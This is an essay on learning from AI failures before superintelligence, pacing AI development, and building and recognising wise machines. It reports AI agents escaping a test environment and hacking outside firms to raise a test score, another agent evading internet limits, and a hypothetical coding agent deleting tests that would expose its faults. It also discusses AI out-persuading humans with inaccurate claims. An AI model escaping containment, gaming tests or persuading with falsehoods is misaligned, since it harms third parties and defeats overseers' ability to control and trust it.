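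The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours into the feed lines, where they exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test such a valve on the ground, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness and vacuum there, and nobody could fly out to replace it. NASA learned from the loss, and a successor reached Mars in 1997. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a comparable failure with ASI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

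Having one chance doesn't by itself make failure likely. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, partly because Apollo 10 had taken the same type of craft to about fifteen kilometres above the surface two months earlier. The chance of failure with AI likewise depends partly on how good a rehearsal developers can have.

### What weaker systems can teach

Developers improve AI in steps, so one might expect each system to reveal the next one's faults while they are still small. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, argues more generally that people are strong enough to recover from their own design errors. That has been true so far, but Bostrom thinks this kind of generalisation from past survival is misleading.

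AI developers already have some incidents to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his own company. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot".

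All three conditions for learning held in July. The damage was small, people found out within days, and the companies could still stop their agents. But the Press Trust of India reported that in September another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training, and that the company again paused work on its most capable models. The developers had learned to stop and investigate, which is valuable, but they had not yet learned how to prevent the behaviour.

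Amodei believes that current models are good enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the risks of powerful AI on the systems of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can look for the causes of this behavior and test remedies.

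The standard reply is that a remedy may work on these models and fail on their successors. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter distinguishes failures people can observe from failures that kill the observer, and adds that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." A shop owner who has watched a cashier for a year, always with a camera over the till, could gradually give him more responsibility and finally the keys to the safe. She would still have no record of how he behaves when he could take everything and get away with it.

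Small steps can also fail to reveal a limit in ordinary engineering. If a builder doubles every dimension of a bridge, its weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of its supports rises only fourfold, so each square centimetre of support carries twice the load. A design that stands at ten metres can therefore collapse at a hundred, however gradually the builder got there. Engineers cope because they know this rule and can calculate where the design will fail. AI researchers have no comparable rule for how a system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, and until they find one, they can't tell which of their lessons will apply to more capable systems.

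Some lessons from weaker systems will probably carry over to stronger ones. A more secure test environment also helps contain a somewhat stronger system, and a company that has practised shutting down its agents will do it faster next time. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that experience with weaker systems can't guarantee success with stronger ones, but this doesn't establish that the stronger ones will almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument also depends on the failure being total. If many systems of similar strength existed and didn't all fail together, people might use some of them to contain one that failed.

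### How much changes before a response arrives

Even a survivable error, noticed at once, does little good if the response takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A simple model shows how much this matters. If a response takes r months and capability doubles every d months, then by the time the response arrives the system has grown by a factor of

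2^(r/d)

During a response that takes 24 months, AI capability would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months and fourfold if it doubled every twelve. Four months is close to the doubling time in the middle one of METR's three trends for AI time horizons.

| Response | Months | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company changes its own testing rules | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Washington and Moscow agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
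| A legislature passes a fairly quick law | 24 | 64 | 4 |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 | 1,024 | 10 |

The one-month and 24-month entries are only illustrations, and the others show how long real institutions took, not how fast anything was growing at the time. Since only the ratio of r to d matters, halving the response time has the same effect as halving the speed of the change. This is one reason for companies to act before legislatures do. In September, Amodei urged companies to jointly set voluntary standards because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

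The model leaves out a lot. Capability has no agreed unit, and a system that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. It might be no more dangerous, or it might have crossed the one threshold that matters. The model also has people aim their response at the system they first saw and never revise it. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added some after ChatGPT appeared. Other responses don't depend on how capable the system is. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its drug charts is better protected against any attack on its computers, whether a person or an AI carries it out.

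The model is too optimistic in other respects. The r months begin only when someone notices the problem, so any time a fault stays hidden adds to the delay. The doubling time may also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, capability grows about 415-fold in 24 months instead of 64-fold.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the same mismatch in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by imagining the technological and social changes of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. At that pace, about eight months would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, though Kennedy's advisers would still need to sleep. In the response-time model, a tenfold acceleration divides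 d by ten while r stays the same, so a technology that would have doubled during the response grows 1,024-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start preparing early for several challenges because they can't safely leave all of them to a later superintelligence. But the thought experiment assumes that machines can speed up every kind of change, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold back both the effects of AI and the response to them. Where Narayanan and Kapoor are right, d is longer than laboratory measurements suggest, though probably not for cyberattacks.

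### Slowing the change until people can keep up

If wisdom can't keep up with a change, people can look for a faster kind of wisdom or try to slow the change. Slowing it avoids premise (5), because it gives people longer to use the judgement they already have. Jonas recommended restraint because people lacked wisdom. Those who now want to slow AI more often think that people could become wise enough about it if they had more time. But if a singularity is by definition a change that nobody can slow, people would have to act before it starts.

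In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories asked for these tools without saying that anyone should use them yet, and that they disagreed among themselves.

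In September, Amodei argued that it was time to press it, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the July incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even "an extra year or two" spent on making AI safe would greatly reduce the risk.

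Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn during it. Suppose that releasing a system would be worth 10 if it is safe and −12 if it isn't, and that it has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces the expected value by 1. If people learn for certain during that year whether the system is safe, they can release it only if it is, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble a year later, and its expected value falls to 0.2. The case for caution would be much stronger if the bad outcome were human extinction, but people would still need to learn something during the delay, or they would eventually face the same choice.

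Writers who favour slowing disagree widely about how long the necessary learning would take. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years. In an article for Time, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that reaching the capabilities of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. To keep growth to 64-fold over thirty years, capability could double at most once every five years. No proposal for moderate pacing is nearly that slow, which is why Yudkowsky wants a halt.

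The measures on offer are much smaller. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day waiting period, and it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, and that the 14-day period, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement would, by Lifland's estimate, delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

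These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. They make little difference in the response-time model when a response takes 24 months and the doubling time is four months. Three days would reduce the 64-fold growth to about 63-fold, two months to about 45-fold, and Amodei's extra year to 8-fold. So the argument for seeking an extra year may be sound, even though the measures proposed so far would not provide one.

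OpenAI's leaders have suggested limits that depend less on dates. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain thresholds until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One measure for the thresholds would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal would tie progress to the quality of the feedback, though Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would help preserve people's power to respond.

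### Getting rivals to slow down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. For example, two companies might each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Both will race, and each will get 1 instead of 3.

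But if a company might lose control of its own system by racing alone, doing so may be worth only 2 to it. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too, and would mainly need proof that the rival had slowed down. For this reason, Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step. So far, there is little such proof. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic postponed a training run, but nobody outside the company saw the original date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

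According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that a general slowdown wasn't needed, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. His position makes sense if each company can see its own dangers and suffers most of the harm from ignoring them. The July incident counts against this, since the agents harmed companies that had no say in how OpenAI tested the agents.

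Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump's objection has some force, since a careful country gains little if a careless one builds the dangerous system first. But a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced.

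Others think Amodei is asking for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Lifland would pause AI research at once and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would reach that conclusion in time. This is a serious gap, because the promise to stop only works if evidence of the danger appears before the disaster.

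Slowing AI therefore calls for honesty about one's motives, verifiable trust, and a willingness to give up an advantage. People have always found these hard, but understanding them does not require a new kind of wisdom.

### What states learned from nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, since a war fought with them might also leave few people to learn from it. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. "We have to learn to think in a new way", its eleven signatories wrote, meaning that people should stop asking how their own side could win a war and start asking how to prevent a war that would be disastrous for every side.

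This was a new question for many governments, but answering it took an old kind of prudence. A wise person who learned what a hydrogen bomb does could see that victory had become pointless, just as a guard who knows why the gates are shut can see when to open them. The manifesto's best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", is an appeal to return to something readers already have.

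A month earlier, John von Neumann, who appears to have been the first to speak of a coming singularity, in a remark to Ulam, had published "Can We Survive Technology?" in Fortune. He argued that technology was running out of room, because earlier inventions had extended human activity across new territory but the newest ones already affected the whole Earth. He didn't think banning dangerous technologies would work, because the useful and harmful ones depend on the same science. He thought people could have only relative safety, through day-to-day judgement, and that this would take "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

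These are ordinary virtues, although von Neumann expected radical change. They also leave a lot of room for disagreement about what to do. According to his obituary in Life magazine, he had favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own nuclear forces, and he presumably considered that policy intelligent.

States learned from several near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, and the following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain, but the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air only after another crashed in Greenland in 1968. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and the military afterwards built a separate site for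 such tests.

They learned some lessons badly or late, often because of secrecy. Kennedy had privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but officials denied any bargain for years. As a result, many Americans concluded that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Few people heard about the incident before the 1990s. The world's stockpile had grown to around 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

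Survival so far is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. The world could easily have run that risk every year and still avoided nuclear war. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it would be under 2 per cent, so the record is evidence against the highest estimates of the risk.

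Nuclear accidents were easier to learn from than a superintelligence's mistakes would be. The bombs in the Greenland crash were the same kind that crews would have dropped in a war, so nobody had to ask whether lessons from a weaker weapon would still apply. Warheads also don't behave differently when tested, as an AI might, and states had decades to improve their procedures. With AI, governments have at least begun earlier on one of the simplest measures. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs only after the crisis in which they had needed it.

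## Wisdom in institutions and machines

A hotline lets two governments do something that neither leader could do alone, however wise. Perhaps the wisdom that a transformation calls for is also something only a group can have. It would then easily meet the first half of the distinct-kind test, since a fully wise person would lack it simply by being one person. But the ability to run a railway also meets that half, so a defender of this idea would still have to show that what the group has is wisdom, and that it works better in unfamiliar conditions than the judgement of the group's members.

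### The civilizational brain

Chowdhury wants his civilizational brain to appeal to all of humanity, which rules out religious and ethnic organisations. Ideally it wouldn't be political either, because he thinks politics divides people. It should meet individual needs locally but pass important matters up to the global level. It should also hold the slowest and most inclusive discussion possible about humanity's purpose, yet act "with lightning quickness" in an emergency. He considers the United Nations for the role but notes that its Security Council is a political body.

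In 2007 he thought humanity had already started on his three steps. The internet was gathering knowledge, and search companies were beginning to connect it. The third step was to build a model for trying things out. He suggested that after an undersea earthquake, computers could predict where and when a tsunami would strike. They might also let the two sides in a conflict experience each other's point of view.

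In December 2004, a warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake off Sumatra within minutes. The tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, but the centre had no system for alerting people around the Indian Ocean, and about 230,000 of them died. Chowdhury is right that better-connected institutions can save lives no individual could. But the centre's staff lacked sensors, contacts and sirens, and nobody would call them unwise for lacking these.

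His wish for a body above politics causes more trouble. Somebody has to decide when to stop the slow discussion and act. Suppose the people running the brain conclude that a laboratory is about to release something catastrophic and want to shut it down tonight. If they are wrong, the public needs some way to overrule or replace them, and any such arrangement is political. Without one, the people running the brain answer to nobody, much like the well-informed tyrant Jonas described. Independent central banks are a partial precedent, since their officials set interest rates without facing voters. But legislatures set the banks' goals and can change them, and people agree far more about stable prices than about the purpose of humanity.

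Chowdhury also has to build his models from past cases. For wholly unknown situations, he recommends a deeper understanding of the universe and takes yoga as a guide, describing it as a union whose parts can still act individually. His biological example doesn't fit that description well. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, lost nearly all their independence. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left and can't survive outside the cell. If people and machines merged in the same way, people might well be the ones who lost their independence.

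Even a group that stays independent and open isn't automatically wiser than its members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority will be right on a yes-or-no question. If each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. In ordinary conditions, experience probably gives most people a better than even chance of being right. After a deep enough change, the same experience could give them a worse than even chance, and consulting more of them would then make the group more likely to be wrong.

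### Universities organised around wisdom

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell wants academics to imitate French Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet. *From knowledge to wisdom* (Maxwell, 2007) defines wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others. Maxwell blames global warming, modern warfare and other global problems on a rapid growth of scientific knowledge without a matching growth in wisdom. He writes that lack of wisdom "did not matter too much" while people had little power to do harm.

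This is close to Jonas's diagnosis, but Maxwell thinks universities can do something about it. He sets out four elementary rules for solving problems:

1. State the basic problem, and keep improving the statement.
2. Propose possible solutions and criticise them.
3. Where necessary, break the problem into smaller, specialised ones.
4. Keep the work on the specialised problems connected to the basic one.

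Universities follow the third rule very well, but Maxwell says they neglect the other three when the problem is how to live. A university might have one department that measures a river's flow, another that designs flood walls and a third that estimates what the houses behind them are worth, but nobody responsible for asking whether the town should move. Maxwell would put such questions at the centre of research. Academics would become a kind of "people's civil service", doing openly for the public what civil servants do in private for governments.

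In a 1989 review of Maxwell's work, Steven Yates called the plan utopian, complaining that it lacked a realistic strategy and did not explain how anyone would override the rich and powerful. Yates argued that Ethiopia was starving because of its corrupt government, and that new aims for scholars would not change that. Maxwell's *In Defence of Seeking Wisdom* (2004) answers that he wants only gradual improvement, and that Enlightenment thinkers transformed an undemocratic society with argument and wit. He adds that Ethiopia's government professed Marxism, so bad ideas had contributed to the suffering.

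The point about Marxism is fair, but it shows that rulers can use scholars' ideas, not that scholars can restrain them. The Enlightenment's influence also took generations, and Condorcet died in a revolutionary prison in 1794. Climate research is a more recent test. Since 1988 an international panel has brought together work on the physics of warming, its effects and possible remedies, which is roughly what Maxwell's fourth rule requires. Yet global annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. They might have risen further without the panel, but Yates was right that power matters as well as understanding.

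Maxwell calls wisdom a "meta-capacity" for applying the skills people already have to new problems, which is very like the metacognition that ordinary wisdom includes. His university reform would spread that capacity more widely, but he doesn't claim that it would produce a new kind of wisdom. The reform would also be slow. In a later paper, he complains that academic philosophy has ignored his argument for nearly fifty years.

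### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity first reduce existential risk to an acceptable level, and only then decide what to do with its future. Ord calls this second stage the Long Reflection, and *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his hope that people will then "be able to take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". According to *Long reflection*, he expects it to last centuries or more, while MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. People would put off irreversible projects, such as settling other stars, until it ended.

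The proposal is attractive if one doubts that people are wise enough to choose humanity's future. People alive now need only agree to leave open the question of what is ultimately valuable, not answer it. They also need no special kind of wisdom, since they would be continuing arguments that philosophers already have, with more time and perhaps better minds.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach such a period, keep it going, or discover the best future through it. Keeping it going would be very hard. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that some group breaks the agreement and does something irreversible. The agreement would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting 300 years (0.999^300), but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk could be no higher than about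 1 in 14,400. An authority strong enough to guarantee that could easily become a threat itself.

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Robin Hanson argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries is inconsistent with anything like the world people know. He also fears that if people managed it, they would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal. Their values would have changed without anyone having decided that the new ones were better. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

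*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. People often learn what they value by living differently, as well as by arguing. The British politician H. H. Asquith rejected the arguments for women's suffrage for years, but changed his mind in 1917 after seeing the work women had done during the First World War.

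People also cannot postpone every question of value, because they need values to decide which changes count as irreversible losses. A ban on settling other planets might look neutral to someone who thinks the planets can wait, but not to someone who thinks every century of delay deprives billions of people of lives worth living. The most serious difficulty is that people would have to get through the dangerous period before the long reflection could begin, so it offers no help with the choices a singularity would force on them first.

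### Building wise machines

Reflection might take less time if machines could do some of it. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. Machines were taking over more kinds of thinking, and the organisers worried that wisdom might be among the last to be automated. The same year, the writer Chris Leong suggested aiming for a "wisdom explosion", in which people use wise AI advisers to help them build wiser ones. Like Good's intelligence explosion, this depends on each round being a real improvement. Engineers can measure whether a new chip is faster, but it isn't clear how anyone would confirm that a new adviser was wiser.

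Johnson and colleagues propose that researchers start by writing new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists use to test people, so that a model couldn't repeat answers from its training data. Human raters would score the model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Some dilemmas would concern the model's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a morally questionable request.

Johnson and colleagues think training will be harder than testing. Developers usually reward a model for its output, so it may learn to please a judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest first teaching the model to recognize when humility is called for, then teaching it to act humbly in those cases. Developers could also make a system pause whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, add a separate module to detect contradictions, or have several independently trained systems check an answer before anyone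 uses it.

They would rather align machines with sound reasoning strategies than with particular values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. But these strategies also favour some values over others. One of their examples is a bias towards inaction when an act might do harm by somebody's standards. That bias suits people who are content with things as they are more than it suits a patient waiting for a new drug.

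Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, goes further and treats wisdom as a separate layer that examines a system's goals before the system pursues them. This examination would cover how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to include, and what could not be undone. Chang imagines a coding agent that, when told to clean up a project, deletes the tests that would have revealed its faults. A good human programmer would understand that the instruction didn't cover deleting those tests, so the agent may have lacked ordinary understanding rather than wisdom.

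Chang answers such objections by arguing that intelligence can serve any goal, however bad, so more intelligence won't supply good goals. That may be true, but a separate layer doesn't supply them either. Its designers would still have to decide whether to count consequences over ten years or ten thousand, and they would need wisdom to do that well.

Chang also admits that wisdom is harder to measure than intelligence. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses questionnaires, tests and games to compare the individual, interpersonal and societal rationality of models and people. Rationality is related to wisdom, but a swindler can be perfectly rational without being wise. METR's recent test, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, comes closer to measuring wisdom because it required judgement about reasons.

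A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues seems to point the other way. Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Both results may be right, because the column study measured how wise the advice seemed to readers. A system could write advice that readers admire but be poor at telling good arguments from bad ones.

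### Vallor's mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor argues that current AI systems can't provide the wisdom people need, because developers train them on records of what people have already said and done. Like mirrors, the systems reflect the past, and they often magnify its most common patterns. She thinks people now need to invent better ways of living together, and fears that they will mistake these reflections of the past for guidance.

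Amazon, for example, once tried to build a recruiting tool from ten years of CVs, most of which came from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and the company abandoned it. The tool had learned a preference for men from the old CVs and applied it to new applicants, although nobody had programmed that preference.

The objection is strongest where people want advice about values. A program can surpass the human examples it is given if it has another way to tell success from failure. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. No rule determines whether a human life has gone well, so a machine that practised giving advice would have no similar result to learn from.

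However, the past also contains dissenting opinions. A language model trained in 1780 on everything in print would have absorbed many defences of slavery and some Quaker attacks on it. Someone who already had doubts about slavery could have used the model to find the Quakers' best arguments and perhaps improve them. But counting opinions would not have shown that the minority was right. A person at the time could have worked that out by thinking about what slavery did to people, and Vallor doubts that a machine with no experience of life can do the same.

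Vallor's own exemplars also learned from the past, so her argument is more convincing as a warning about what machines tend to do by default than as a proof that no machine could be wise.

### Recognising a wise adviser

Johnson and colleagues ask how people would know if someone did build a wiser machine. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a similar problem about doctors. He argues that to tell a real doctor from an impostor, one has to question them about health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can judge the answers. People who lack the wisdom a transformation calls for would likewise be unable to judge whether an adviser who claimed to have it really did.

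People do manage to choose doctors. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Each would be weaker for a machine advising on something unprecedented. Several machines might agree only because they learned from the same data. The people who issued the machine's credentials would themselves have needed a way to recognise wisdom. The machine might also hide any interests it had.

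Goldman thought track records were probably the best evidence, but no one has a track record in a new situation. Researchers could try to create one artificially by training a system only on texts from before 1750, describing the first cotton mills to it, and comparing its advice with what happened next. This would be a fairer test than asking modern models about events they have already read about. But it would still test the system on a change that people survived, and the researchers would judge its advice by values that the change had helped to form.

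In *Wise machines?*, written after IBM's Watson computer beat human quiz champions, Allen and Wallach (2011) worried about students trusting machines whose reliability they couldn't evaluate. They recommended teaching people the limits of the technology, which works only while people can find those limits. A student can catch a machine's arithmetic mistake, but she may be unable to tell whether surprising advice is a mistake or an insight beyond her understanding.

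People may also make the opposite error and reject good advice. For *The Future of Computing and Wisdom* (Pargman, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019), researchers wrote summaries of imaginary papers from 2068. One, by Britta Schulte, describes a care home whose elderly residents keep ignoring virtual assistants' suggestions. The proposed solution is to give the suggestion, educate anyone who refuses it, and overrule anyone who still refuses. The residents' refusals would look like errors to correct if the assistants really did know best, but refusing is also the residents' only protection if the assistants are wrong.

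The ten designers and engineers at the workshop where researchers discussed these summaries could not imagine a future in which technology itself was wise. Ten people are too few to show much, and people in 1900 couldn't have imagined many things that later happened. Still, people will find it hard to recognize a wise machine if they have no idea what one would be like.

Chang uses Odysseus as an example of wisdom because he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. But Odysseus hadn't worked out the danger for himself. He learned of it from Circe, a witch who had earlier turned some of his men into pigs. He still had reasons to believe her. She had sworn an oath not to harm him, turned his men back, and given him directions to the underworld that proved correct. He also kept control of the ship, and the precaution she suggested would have inconvenienced him very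 little if the Sirens had turned out to be harmless.

### Why being convinced is poor evidence

When an adviser has no track record, people will probably judge it by whether its arguments convince them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to distrust this test. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people in Britain and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system whose task was to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

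| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them, and the best could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them studied how the AI would have handled their own conversations, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

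The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This fits earlier experiments in which, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), factual richness mattered more than tailoring a message to the person.

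Accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion, which suggests that people were not responding to good evidence. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot.

There is a simple way to calculate how much being convinced should count for. Let R mean that the advice is right, W that it is wrong, and C that it convinces the listener. Then

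P(R | C) / P(W | C) = [P(C | R) / P(C | W)] × [P(R) / P(W)]

Suppose a woman thinks a piece of advice is as likely to be right as wrong. A friend who argues clumsily would convince her 60 per cent of the time if the advice were right and 20 per cent if it were wrong. If the friend convinces her, the odds that the advice is right become 3 to 1, and she should be 75 per cent confident in it. A brilliant machine might convince her 90 per cent of the time if the advice were right and 85 per cent if it were wrong. If the machine convinces her, she should be only about 51 per cent confident, because it is so persuasive that it would have convinced her almost as often if the advice were wrong.

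The experiments don't show that AI advisers usually mislead people. The researchers had told the systems to persuade, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and many of the policies have no agreed right answer. The participants were also talking to strangers in a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later and found that most of the effect had faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI. Waiting before acting on advice would therefore remove much of its influence. But waiting doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones, so they may also lose confidence in advice they should have taken.

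Slowing a machine down to human speed would help for the same reason, though it would give up some of the speed that made machine help attractive. Another option is to ask only for advice people can check. Someone who can't find the way out of a maze can still follow a suggested route and see whether it works. Advice to start enhancing people's minds is harder to check, because the people who followed it would judge it with minds that the enhancement had changed.

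Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, suggests that machines prompt people to think better instead of giving them conclusions. An AI tool might ask a town council who would be affected by a decision, present the other side's case, or point out that the discussion has covered only the next two years. Koon offers no data, but *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that similar conversations can make people more aware that their beliefs may be wrong. However, whoever designs the questions can steer the answers.

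Still, councillors can often recognize a good question even if they would never have thought of it, so they have less need to take the machine's wisdom on trust. But questions can't help them understand very far beyond what they already do. If a decision depended on something only the machine could understand, it would have to tell them, and they would again have to decide whether to believe it.
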